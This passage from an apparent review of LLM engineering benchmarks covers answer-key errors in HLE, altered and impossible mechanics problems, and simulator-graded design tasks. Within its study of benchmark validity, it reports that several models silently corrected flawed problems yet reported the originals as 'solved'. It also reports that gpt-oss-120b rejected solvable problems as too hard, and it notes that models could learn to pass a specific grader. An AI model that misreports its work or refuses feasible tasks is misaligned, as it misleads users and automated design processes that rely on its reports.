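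They also dropped several questions that had more than one defensible answer. One uses Basquin's law, which relates the size of a repeated stress to the number of cycles a part survives before it fails from fatigue. The answer depends on a maximum number of cycles that the question doesn't state. The answer key uses ten million, although one million is an equally standard choice. Basquin's law makes the stress proportional to the number of cycles raised to a small negative power. With a typical exponent of −0.1, going from one million cycles to ten million lowers the permissible stress by about 21%. An engineer would look up which convention applies to the job, but a model has to guess which one the question's author had in mind.

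### Did half of HLE need revision?

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is the source of reports that almost half of HLE needed revision. It covered all 2,500 questions, with separate checks of the question, the final answer and the worked solution. Outside specialists assessed each part. Leading models then attempted every question eight times to see whether they could reproduce the answer, and in-house experts made the decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Where a question looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions, or 46% of the test. The team labelled the other 689 uncertain.

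The 46% includes revisions that changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on a model's score, and others that repaired notation in the question, so it overstates the share of wrong keys. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many revisions could affect the marking. The corrections raised GPT-5.2's score by 9.95 points across all the text-only questions, and by 38.0 points on those whose wording or answer had changed. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up 9.95 ÷ 38.0, or about 26%, of the text-only test. The same calculation gives about 26% for four of the six other models in the results table, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. The share of wrong keys among the questions that the team resolved should be lower than 26%, because that figure includes changes to wording.

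The gains warrant some caution. The auditors used models' answers to find suspect keys and suggest repairs, so the new keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give. The auditors also work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. But there is no sign that they favoured the company's models, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking's gain of 8.2 points was below the average.

One of the auditors' corrections shows how hard it can be to decide whether an answer key is wrong. The question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that the main model accepts or rejects. It asks what share of the proposals the main model should accept if the two models are identical. The original key was "less than 1", because the two run slightly different calculations on the hardware and rounding makes their outputs differ a little. The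 auditors changed it to exactly 1, which is mathematically correct for the algorithm. But the original key described what an engineer could observe on a real machine, so the question should have specified whether it meant the algorithm or its behavior on hardware.

The audit settles very little about engineering. The team repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they felt experts could reach a firm verdict. Among the engineering questions that didn't pass the first stage, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers stayed uncertain. The reviewers almost never declared an engineering solution wrong, but mostly couldn't decide whether it was right. The answer to an engineering question often depends on a convention or an assumption, as in the fatigue question, and a short question may not state it.

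### How wrong keys limit the score

A model that always gives the true answer loses a mark wherever the key is wrong. If a share $e$ of the keys are wrong, a model that answers a fraction $a$ of the sound questions correctly, and matches a wrong key with probability $m$, has an expected score of

$$S = a(1-e) + me$$

For a perfect model, $a$ is 1 and $m$ is close to 0, so it would score about $1-e$. With MMLU's 6.5% error rate, that is 93.5%. If all of the disputed 15.4% in HLE were wrong, a perfect model would score 84.6%, and a model that scored 53.2% would have solved about 63% of the sound questions. (This assumes that Mercor's selection of questions has the same error rate as the whole test.) Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified limit coding scores in the same way.

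Wrong answer keys also affect comparisons between models, and they don't hurt all models equally. If they did, every gap would shrink a little, and a 10-point difference on sound questions would appear as about 8.5 points on HLE. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues later changed, Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% before the corrections and GPT-5.2 scored 14%. After the corrections, GPT-5.2 led by 52% to 49%. On the full text-only test, no model overtook another after the corrections, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9.

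It isn't clear why some models did better on the faulty versions. Some of the faults were only in the notation, and a model may be able to work out what was meant. More worryingly, the models may have already seen the published answers, including the wrong ones. A score well above the ceiling is suspicious too, because sound reasoning doesn't usually lead to the same wrong answers as the published ones.

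### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even with a correct answer key, checking only the final answer can also give a model too much credit. Yeadon and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each to solve 79 physics questions in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the correct final answer, but 24 of those (16%) contained an error in at least one step.

A false claim about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the model's own earlier work counted as an error. Leaving out a proof did not, nor did abandoning an approach, provided that the model said nothing false along the way. A model could make an error and still reach the correct answer, for example when two mistakes cancelled out or it guessed well. The three models scored 65% under the usual marking rule, but would have scored 55% if solutions also had to be free of errors.

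The 16% is less certain than the count of correct answers. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, while two language models debated the errors in all 237. The human and machine verdicts matched in 96% of cases on whether the final answer was correct, but in only 79% on whether the reasoning contained an error. When both identified a faulty step, it was the same step about half the time. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and 16 of the 24 cases depend on his decisions. Some of the false steps may also not have affected the result. The finding still matters for engineering, where someone else usually has to check a calculation and may reuse it with different numbers, in which case two mistakes that originally cancelled out may no longer do so.

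### Cheaper ways to fill a test

Generating questions to fill a grid of topics is cheaper than commissioning them from specialists. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* divides nine engineering fields into 55 subdomains, such as steel design and reaction engineering. It combines each subdomain with seven kinds of task, from definitions to design and troubleshooting, and three levels of difficulty (undergraduate, graduate and professional). Each of the resulting 1,155 cells holds 50 questions with answers, for a total of 57,750.

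The grid guarantees coverage that the general tests lack. Civil engineering, with eight subdomains, has 8,400 records, and chemical engineering has 6,300. A user can see whether a model is worse at troubleshooting than at calculation, or whether it does poorly in one subdomain. But with 50 questions per cell, the user can detect only large differences. With pass-or-fail marking and a pass rate near 80%, the standard error in one cell would be almost 6 percentage points. Even coverage also doesn't ensure sensible weighting. A definition in construction management counts as much as a professional-level problem in concrete design, where a mistake could cause a building to collapse.

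ERI relies heavily on language models to evaluate answers, which makes the method somewhat circular. To address this, its designers used models from different companies, averaged the verdicts of several judges and looked at how often the leading models agreed. From this they put an upper limit of 1.7% on the risk of hallucinated, or invented, content. This is a useful check on random mistakes but a much weaker one on mistakes that models share, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and can agree on the same wrong formula. The 1.7% is therefore not comparable with the error rates that human auditors found in HLE.

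ERI also left little room for higher scores when it was released. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, all from 2025, averaged above 4.30 out of 5. Several generations of stronger models have followed, so ERI is now probably more useful for finding weaknesses in small models than for ranking the best ones. It was also meant to serve as training material, but a developer who trains a model on its records can no longer use them to test that model fairly.

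Another cheap method is to write the questions during the test. *DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) uses a program that looks up a fact, turns it into a question and marks the model's reply against the source. If the model is right, the program asks a more specialised question about a concept the model mentioned. It asks 30 questions at each level and stops when too few lines of questioning remain. There is no fixed answer key to leak. In trials on medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing, the ranking of five models changed from one subject to another, which is a good reason to test a model in the field where it will be used. Sheppert notes that the results depend on the model that checks the answers, so they can be used to compare models but not to certify how accurate any of them is. The method also suits facts better than calculations, because a program can look up the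 density of concrete but usually not the bending moment in a particular frame.

Both methods make it easy to produce many questions, but *Rethinking Domain-Specific LLM Benchmark Construction* (2025) argues that a larger test often isn't a better one. It proposes a framework called Comp-Comp, short for comprehensiveness and compactness, in which a test should cover the whole field without including redundant or off-topic material. Test designers add material in rounds with both aims in mind. The paper tries this out by building a test of knowledge about a single university.

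The same argument can be applied to engineering. If 900 of a test's 1,000 questions are about simply supported beams, the score mostly measures knowledge of beams, and another 500 beam questions would make it more precise without making it a better measure of structural engineering. Fifty questions on soil or connections would help more. However, the case study covered a university's courses and regulations, which are a much smaller and tidier subject than a branch of engineering, so it doesn't show how well the method would work in engineering. A smaller test also has larger sampling errors, and near-duplicates are useful for checking whether a model can still solve a problem after the numbers change.

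All of these methods still need a trustworthy answer key. For calculations, it is fairly easy to compute the key with software, as Yang and Wang did with two solvers for their beams.

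## Textbook engineering problems, altered problems and impossible problems

Software can compute the right answer to a textbook problem, but checking a model's answer against it doesn't show why the model failed. The model may have failed to recall a formula, misread the question or made an arithmetic error. Nor does a correct answer show whether the model worked it out or had memorized it. Test designers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing about the problem and testing the model again. They can change the numbers, supply the formula or replace a drawing with a written description. They can also change a measurement so that the problem has no solution, to see whether the model points this out.

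### One drone at three levels of difficulty

*EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,760 text-only problems: 939 in systems and control, 467 in chemical and biological engineering, and 354 in physical and structural engineering. It sorts them into three levels, using a drone as the example to illustrate each level.

A Level 1 problem needs one formula. For example, if a drone draws 200 W for 30 minutes (1,800 seconds), its energy use is power multiplied by time, or 200 × 1,800 = 360,000 joules.

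Level 2 problems take several steps. For example, a drone flies 6 km at 30 km/h, drawing 180 W on the flat second half and 20% more on the uphill first half. Can an 8,000 mAh, 11.1 V battery support the trip? The flight takes 12 minutes. Six minutes at 216 W uses 21.6 watt-hours and six minutes at 180 W uses 18, for a total of 39.6. The battery holds 8 × 11.1 = 88.8 watt-hours, which is enough.

At Level 3, the model has to design a drone system for urban delivery that balances range, payload and cost. The task has no single right answer, so a rubric gives up to 10 points for each of four abilities: picking out the relevant information, applying engineering knowledge, weighing conflicting aims and handling uncertainty (for example, by keeping a 20% battery reserve).

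The 43 Level 3 problems come from mathematical modelling competitions, and some are only loosely related to engineering. One is about allocating pens on a sheep farm, and another is about a team game in which eight people pull ropes to bounce a ball on a drum. Levels 1 and 2 draw on university coursework and public benchmarks, including MMLU, SuperGPQA and the grade-school test GSM8K. Many models had probably seen some of these problems in training.

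Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models, none newer than early 2025. Most scored between 70% and 90% on Level 1. On Level 2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 80%, while some small models fell below 40%. GPT-4.1 was the best model on Level 3, averaging 7.1 out of 10 on the original problems and 7.0 on reworded ones. The human solutions averaged 8.73 and 8.74.

That human score is a demanding standard. For the original problems, it comes from prize-winning competition entries, graded with rubrics based on the official marking criteria those entries had met. Top students did equally well on the reworded problems, so the selection of winning entries doesn't fully explain the gap. But the comparison is still with excellent students on competition problems rather than practising engineers at work.

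GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the Level 3 answers, including their own, and people then reviewed the scores. Judging its own answers doesn't seem to have raised GPT-4.1's scores, which averaged 7.05 on the original problems when only the models marked them and 7.21 when only people did.

Models that did well on Levels 1 and 2 also tended to do well on Level 3. Zhou and colleagues call the correlation clearly positive but give no coefficient. The most notable exception was Llama 4, which did well on the structured problems but averaged only 3.8 on Level 3. In one answer it scored zero for weighing conflicting aims because it left out the trade-off analysis. Accuracy on textbook problems was therefore a useful but unreliable guide to how these models handled open-ended ones.

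### What each rewritten version diagnoses

EngiBench has three rewritten versions of the Level 1 and 2 problems. Language models drafted them and people checked them. The average scores were:

| Version | What changes | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| Altered | Numbers, wording or both | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Knowledge supplied | Adds formulas, constants and unit conversions | 85.5% | 68.6% |
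| Context removed | Leaves only the mathematics | 89.4% | 79.2% |

Each difference in score suggests a different weakness. A drop on the altered version suggests that the model relied on familiar wording or a remembered answer. A gain when the problem supplies the formulas suggests that the model had trouble recalling or choosing them. A further gain when the engineering context is removed suggests that the model could do the calculation but had trouble turning the description into equations.

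Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, showed all three weaknesses on Level 2. Its accuracy fell from about 49% on the original problems to 37% on the altered ones. It scored 54% with the knowledge supplied and 69% with the context removed. GPT-4.1 Nano dropped 9.3 points on the altered problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped only 1.2 points on them and gained about 2.5 points on each of the other two versions.

How the team produced the altered problems makes the drops harder to interpret. The team instructed the rewriting model to make the answer "as difficult as possible", so some of the new problems may simply be harder than the originals. The model could also leave a problem unchanged if it couldn't find a suitable rewrite, which would make the average drop smaller. The 5.0-point average drop on Level 2 is therefore a poor measure of memorisation, although the difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini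 2.5 Flash still shows that the changes affected some models much more than others.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a sharper version of this test on mathematics problems that the model has already solved. It changes a single number in the problem or, separately, rewords the problem without changing its meaning. After the number changes, a model that relies on memory may repeat the old answer instead of working out the new one. Suppose the drone now draws 200 W on the flat instead of 180 W, and still 20% more uphill. The trip then needs 44 watt-hours. A model that answers 39.6 has probably remembered the original answer, while one that answers 43 has more likely made a slip. A plain accuracy score counts both as wrong. The same kind of test can reveal contamination.

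Removing the context also removes some of the reasoning. In one EngiBench problem, a platform 2 m wide sinks 0.01 m into water under a load of 60 kg, and the model has to find its length. An engineer would equate the load with the weight of the displaced water and solve for the length. In the rewritten problem, the model only has to evaluate x = 60 / (2 × 0.01 × 1000), so a correct answer is weak evidence of mathematical reasoning. The gain of 17.6 points over the altered Level 2 problems does indicate that arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle for these models, but it can't show whether they had more trouble with the language, the physics or the algebra.

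### Newer models and different mistakes

The conference version of EngiBench, published in 2026, still covers only models from early 2025 or earlier. *EngTrace* better reflects current performance on similar exam-style problems. It used each of 150 templates to generate 15 problems with different numbers, and the top five of 11 models scored between 97% and 99%.

Changing the numbers in a problem also shows how reliably a model solves that kind of problem. The small model gpt-oss-20b averaged 81% but solved all 15 problems for only 31% of the templates. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had the best average, solved all 15 for 90%. A test with one problem per template would hide much of this difference.

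*EngTrace* repeats two of the alterations and gets different results. Rewording the problems without changing any numbers had no significant effect on any of the 11 models. Supplying the equations raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 6.8 points but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.4 mini. Engineers read 137 wrong answers from four models and found that most came from calculation slips. The weaker models of early 2025 mostly had trouble setting up a problem, whereas stronger models from 2026 usually set up textbook problems correctly and make most of their few remaining errors in the arithmetic.

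### Problems that come with a drawing

Both of these tests leave out diagrams, which are common in engineering textbooks. For *SoM-1K*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,065 illustrated problems from textbooks and student competitions on the strength of materials, the study of how loaded parts such as bars, shafts and beams deform and fail. They also wrote a description of each diagram to test whether models did better with words than with the picture.

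The best of the eight models, Qwen-plus, scored 56.6%, using the descriptions because it can't read images. GPT-3.5 scored 1.0%. Experts marked the answers more strictly than in most tests, requiring sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. A language model had been tried as the judge, but it agreed with the experts on only 83% of a sample of 200 problems.

The experts examined 100 problems that no model had solved and identified the earliest mistake in each answer. When Qwen-VL worked from the diagrams, 34% of its failures began with missed or misread information. When descriptions replaced the diagrams, the share fell to 6%, but other errors remained. It still got all 100 problems wrong because the sample included only problems that every model had failed. Across all the models, the most common mistake was a gap in engineering knowledge, such as giving a force the wrong sign in a moment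 equation.

Calculation slips could be just as serious. One model used the right formula for a minimum diameter but got the cube root wrong and answered 2.1 cm instead of 5.5 cm. Stress in that formula is inversely proportional to the cube of the diameter, so a part made to the model's answer would carry about 18 times the allowable stress.

Two newer tests combine drawings with unfamiliar problems. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) found that accuracy on statics questions was lower with diagrams and changed numbers than with the original plain text. The original questions came from ChatGPT, which may have made the text versions unusually easy for language models. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) contains 98 statics tasks from textbooks and 102 written for the benchmark. Many of the new figures span 30 drawing styles, so a model can't rely on having seen the usual textbook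 layout.

### Changing one fact to make a problem impossible

These altered problems all still have an answer. An engineer may also receive a problem that contradicts itself, perhaps because somebody misread a gauge or copied a load incorrectly. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether models would flag such problems. They wrote pairs of mechanics problems, one solvable and one impossible, that differ in a single value or assumption.

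The main set has 30 pairs, six from each of five designs. The impossible versions describe:

- a beam under more load than it can carry before it collapses;
- a beam that has lifted off the ground at a point where a gauge shows it moving down;
- a curved strip that is supposed to snap through to the other side but is too shallow to do so;
- a turbine disk spinning faster than the speed at which it would burst;
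- a disk that is supposed to grip its shaft after a test that would have loosened it.

As with the two-span steel beam, two programs had to agree on every answer. For the beam on the ground, one program writes the bent shape as a combination of exponential functions and searches for the points where the beam leaves the ground. The other works along the beam in steps and adjusts its starting values until the conditions at the far end are met. Both programs use the same mechanical theory, so their agreement guards against coding errors but not against a mistake in the theory. OpenSees, an established structural analysis program, also checked three of the five designs and confirmed every flaw in them. These checks are much stronger than the expert review that missed wrong answer keys in other tests.

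### The beam and the gauge

One 7.8 m beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't pull it down. The beam carries 130 kN at 3.7 m from the left end and 510 kN at 6.2 m. The heavier load near the right end tips the beam, so the leftmost 2.15 m lifts off the bed and the left end rises by 3.49 mm.

A rough hand calculation also suggests that the left end should lift. Together, the two loads act at (130 × 3.7 + 510 × 6.2) / 640, or about 5.69 m from the left end. A rigid beam on such a bed stays in full contact only if the combined load falls within its middle third, which here runs from 2.6 m to 5.2 m. The real beam bends, so the exact uplift requires the full calculation.

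In the solvable version, a gauge shows that the beam's left end has risen 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, the gauge shows that it has dropped 2.84 mm. Everything else is the same, including the five questions: which ends lift, how much of the beam stays in contact with the bed, how hard the bed pushes at its peak, how large the greatest sagging moment is and how far the end rises. The prompt contains no warning that the problem may be flawed. Yang and Wang count a reply as a rejection if it gives the status "cannot solve" or omits a required answer.

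GPT-6-Astra chose "cannot solve" and explained that the beam should rise by about 3.49 mm, which contradicts the gauge reading. Claude Fable 5.1 identified the same contradiction but ignored the gauge, calculated the uplift and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 treated the reading as proof that the end had stayed down. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the reading as the actual displacement and based its answer on it.

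### Solving a problem and questioning it

Standard problems hardly separated the stronger models. Yang and Wang gave 13 models 52 of them, each on a single topic, and 11 models solved between 45 and 52. A separate set of 25 harder problems, from the same five designs as the pairs, produced a much wider spread. These are the results for nine of the 14 models that attempted the harder set:

| Model | Harder problems solved (of 25) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) | Solvable versions rejected (of 30) |
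|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 |

Across all 14 models, those that solved more problems also tended to reject more impossible ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were exceptions. Opus 4.8 solved three more of the harder problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected only 7 impossible ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28. Difficulty doesn't explain Opus 4.8's low count, because it solved 25 of the 30 solvable versions and rejected the impossible version in only 5 of those 25 pairs.

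The solvable versions also show when a rejection means very little. The model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems without finding any of their flaws. It also rejected 14 solvable ones, and the only reason it gave in each case, solvable or impossible, was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

Models were much better at finding mistakes when asked to look for them. In another part of the study, they checked worked solutions, some of which contained a wrong step, and Sonnet 5 spotted all 21 faulty ones. When it was given 20 flawed problems on standard topics, it rejected only 5 without a warning, but 16 when it was told to check for flaws and could choose a "flawed" status. *TrussTutor-Bench* also asks models to find the first wrong step in a solution, but a good result on such a task doesn't mean that a model will question a problem without being asked.

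Even the strongest models missed some flaws in the standard problems. Opus 5.5 rejected 18 of the 20 and GPT-6-Astra rejected 16, although both rejected all 30 in the harder set. A perfect score on five kinds of flaw may therefore not carry over to others. Because the two sets contain different kinds of flaws, these results don't prove that models are less careful with easy problems.

### Small samples and an unexpected retest

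The 25 harder problems are too few to rank the best models, since a score of 23 out of 25 has a 95% interval of 75% to 98%. The difference in rejection rates between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is far too large for sampling error to explain, with intervals of 79–98% and 12–41%. But the 30 pairs are variations on only five designs, and Yang and Wang chose most of those designs because Sonnet 5 had failed trial versions, which makes comparisons with that model less fair.

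Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in its first three runs. When it was retested about a day later with the same prompts and model name, it rejected only 12. It still solved 28 of the 30 solvable versions, so it hadn't become worse at mechanics. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the name or whether its behaviour varies more than the first three runs had shown. The later rejection rate of 40% was below the first run's 95% interval of 59–88%. An interval that accounts only for the choice of problems can be far too narrow for this kind of behaviour.

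Opus 5's lead over the older Opus 4.8 also shrank in the retest, from 23 rejections against 7 to 12 against 9, which is too close to show a real difference. Sonnet 5.5 kept its large lead over Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5 attempted only 16 of the impossible problems before the researchers reached a usage limit.

### The choice of status labels

When they ran the retest, Yang and Wang also tried a different answer format. They replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed", listed five types of defect and asked for a one-sentence reason, but didn't add an instruction to check the problem. The table shows each result with the old format and then the new one, out of 30 pairs (16 for Sonnet 5).

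| Model | Impossible versions rejected | Solvable versions solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The old label may have caused some of the misses. "Cannot solve" sounds like an admission that the model isn't able to do the work, but a model can find the flaw and still calculate what the beam would really do. "Flawed" describes the problem rather than the model's ability. But the new format also hinted strongly at a flaw by listing possible defects. Opus 4.8 had failed to mention the flaw in most of its earlier misses, so the format probably made it check more carefully as well as report differently.

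With the new format, three of the four models solved fewer of the solvable versions, and only a few of those losses can be false alarms. All four models did better on rejections, but when both versions are counted, the format slightly hurt Sonnet 5.5 and greatly helped the other three.

### Is it wrong to repair the problem?

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 gave 90 replies to impossible problems in their first runs. Twelve failed to reject the problem, though all 12 mentioned the flaw. In 11 of them, the model answered a corrected problem and still reported "solved". Eight of these ignored the gauge and gave the right answers for a beam that lifts off. Two replaced an impossible load with the largest load the beam could carry, and one treated the supposedly tight disk as loose. Language models rather than human experts classified the replies, but a numerical check supports the classification,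 since the answers in all 11 replies match a physically possible version of the problem.

A practising engineer might well do the same, since gauges fail and people write down the wrong sign. If a reading in a colleague's notes contradicted the mechanics, it would be reasonable to say so and work out the answer without it. An engineer who read Fable 5.1's reply would see the warning and get a useful calculation.

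On the other hand, the model can't verify that the gauge is at fault. Perhaps the reading is correct and the problem gives the wrong position for the heavy load, or something is holding the left end down. In either case, the calculated uplift would not apply to the actual beam. *EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) lists "altering key data" among the common errors in engineering solutions, because the results no longer correspond to the intended problem. But the paper objects to arbitrary changes that make a problem easier to solve, and dropping a reading that contradicts everything else is less arbitrary.

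The stronger objection is that software that reads only the status would miss the repairs, treat all 11 problems as solved and pass the numbers to the next step. In six of the replies, the model mentioned the correction in the "reason" field, where a more careful program could find it. In the other five, it mentioned the correction only in the text, where a person would see it but a program would not. A reply that is helpful in a conversation could therefore be dangerous in an automated design process.

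It is therefore often sensible for a model to repair a flawed problem, but it is a mistake to then report the original as solved. GPT-6-Astra rejected the problem and still told the engineer how far the beam should rise. The answer format is also partly to blame, because it gave the model no way to report that it had solved a corrected version. A third status for that case, with a required field for the changed value, would let a benchmark distinguish a disclosed repair from a missed flaw.

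## Engineering tasks graded by simulators and design checks

A design task usually has many right answers, unlike most textbook problems, so benchmark designers grade how the design performs instead of comparing it with an answer key. The model writes code, a drawing or a list of dimensions in a form that software can read. A program runs or simulates the design and measures properties such as deflection, temperature or speed, and the grader compares the measurements with the requirements.

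### A controller for a heated tank

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a benchmark that applies this method to 101 tasks in nine fields, from structures and control systems to computer chips. One task is to design a controller that keeps a stirred chemical tank at a constant temperature by adjusting a steam valve.

The model first has to describe how the tank responds to a change in the steam supply. A graph shows the temperature reaching 28.3% of its final change after 23 seconds and 63.2% after 36 seconds. The task fits this with a delay θ and a time constant τ:

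$$G(s) = \frac{e^{-\theta s}}{1+\tau s}$$

For this formula, the two readings fall at θ + τ/3 and θ + τ. The 13 seconds between them equal two-thirds of τ, so τ = 19.5 s and θ = 16.5 s.

The controller must then meet four requirements. The gain margin and phase margin, which measure how far the system is from instability, must be at least 7 dB and 60° respectively. After a change in the target temperature, the tank's temperature must overshoot by no more than 10% and settle within 150 seconds.

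A common choice is a proportional-integral controller, which reacts to the current error and to its accumulated total. If its integral part matches the tank's time constant, so that $C(s) = K(1 + 1/\tau s)$, everything depends on the gain K. Working through three values by hand gives:

| Gain K | Gain margin | Phase margin | Overshoot | Settling time (to 2%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 11.9 dB | 67° | under 1% | about 90 s | Pass |
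| 0.59 | 9.9 dB | 61° | 4% | about 100 s | Pass |
| 1.18 | 3.9 dB | 33° | 50% | over 150 s | Fail |

The first two controllers differ but are both correct, so a grader that compared coefficients with a reference would wrongly reject at least one. EngDesign's grader instead reads θ, τ and the coefficients from labelled fields, runs a simulation and returns a pass or fail, a score out of 100 and a log. A design passes only if it meets every requirement, but the score gives partial credit, for example to a controller that is stable but too slow.

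Each task comes with a reference design that meets all the requirements, which proves the task is possible. More than 40 contributors proposed 186 tasks, and 101 passed two rounds of review, the second by university faculty in the relevant field.

### What EngDesign found

Guo and colleagues gave each task to 12 models or model settings three times. These are the pass rates for five of them:

| Model | All tasks | Robotics | Control | Structures | Mechanical |
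|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4% | 63.3% | 35.2% | 38.5% | 23.8% |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 34.0% | 46.7% | 27.8% | 35.9% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.6% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 30.8% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.7% | 26.7% | 18.5% | 25.6% | 0% |

(The paper's main table gives o3's structural pass rate as 30.8%, but only the 38.5% in its appendix fits the text-only results.)

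All these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The comparisons between fields are also rough, since there are only seven mechanical tasks and 13 structural ones. No model passed any of the five analog circuit tasks.

Guo and colleagues also read the failed answers from three models. Gaps in engineering knowledge and broken constraints made up roughly 55–67% of the errors they labelled, and calculation slips at most 9%. In *EngTrace*, by contrast, most of the wrong answers that engineers examined came from calculation slips. The difference makes sense, because a textbook problem specifies which quantities to calculate, while a design task leaves more of that to the designer.

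But some tasks require work that no engineer would do by hand. In one, the model must find the stiffest way to arrange a limited amount of material in a beam divided into about 8,000 small elements, and report the resulting flexibility as a number. An engineer would run an optimisation program. In the main test, the model had to reply without first trying its design in the simulator, and o4-mini estimated the number from a formula for a solid beam. The estimate was poor, but that doesn't show that o4-mini couldn't have used the right software.

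Feedback helped a great deal. On a subset of 71 tasks, four models tried to improve their previous design after seeing its score and the grader's log. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60%. The analog circuits still failed. Revising a design from feedback is closer to how engineers work with a simulator, but the log came from the same program that decided the final mark, so a model could also learn how to pass that particular grader.

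### One success in five attempts

Ten rounds of feedback are different from ten separate attempts. For separate attempts, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only failures. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

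The same model can therefore score 30% or 92%, depending on k. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, all five attempts succeed only about 0.2% of the time.

Pass@5 is a fair measure when the simulator covers every requirement, because the simulator can then pick out the attempt that worked, and the only extra work is four more runs. If an engineer has to check all five designs to find the good one, the checking takes up much of the labour saved.

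EngDesign also measures consistency by dividing the number of tasks a model passed in all three trials by the number it passed at least once. The result was 0.61 for o3 and 0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Combined with o3's average pass rate of 34.4%, this implies that o3 passed 40–46% of the tasks at least once, but only 24–28% in all three trials.

### Improving a design a hundred times

A pass mark also gives no credit for improving an acceptable design, which is a large part of engineering. *Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 47 optimisation tasks, including making a truss lighter, charging a battery faster, raising the yield of a chemical reaction and speeding up computer code.

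Every task starts with a working but often simple design, called the baseline. The model proposes a change, and an evaluator returns two things: whether the design meets all the hard constraints ($v = 1$ if it does) and a score $s$. The model sees the result and tries again until it has used up its budget of B attempts. Its final result is the best design that met the constraints:

$$s^* = \max_{0 \le t \le B,\; v_t = 1} s_t$$

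A light truss that would fail under its load therefore earns no credit. According to the project's website, Einsia AI's *Frontier-Engineering Bench* (2026), software computes all the scores without a model judge.

Nine models had 100 attempts at each task, with a search program called OpenEvolve managing the revisions. GLM-5 beat the baseline on 46 of the 47 tasks (97.9%). Any improvement counts as a win, so the win rate doesn't measure how large the gains were. GLM-5 got the same credit for raising the accuracy of a car's pressure sensors from 0.9617 to 0.9628 as for increasing the payload of a lunar landing by 49%. The baselines also vary in quality. Claude Opus 4.6 cut the weight of a 45-bar truss by 82%, which suggests that the starting design was very heavy.

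Ranking the models against each other gives a different leader. GPT-5.4 had the best average rank, at 3.54, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.63 and GLM-5 at 4.34, though GPT-5.4 made no improvement on the three structural tasks. Its lead over Opus 4.6 is also too small to establish which model is better from one run each. GPT-5.4 had an average rank of 5.68 in its first run, before the researchers reran all 47 tasks for that model and replaced the old results. That change in rank is more than 20 times its lead over Opus 4.6, and the paper reports no such rerun for the other models.

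The study's findings about how designs improve are more useful. In a longer test of 500 attempts per task, gpt-oss-120b made most of its improvements in roughly the first 30 attempts, and later improvements were rarer and smaller. With a fixed budget of 256 attempts, one long series did better than several short ones, and sixteen series of 16 attempts reached 91% of the single series' score on average. Building on earlier results worked better than starting again in these tasks. Pass@k can't measure this difference because it counts every attempt as a fresh start.

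### Circuits, drawings and simulation files

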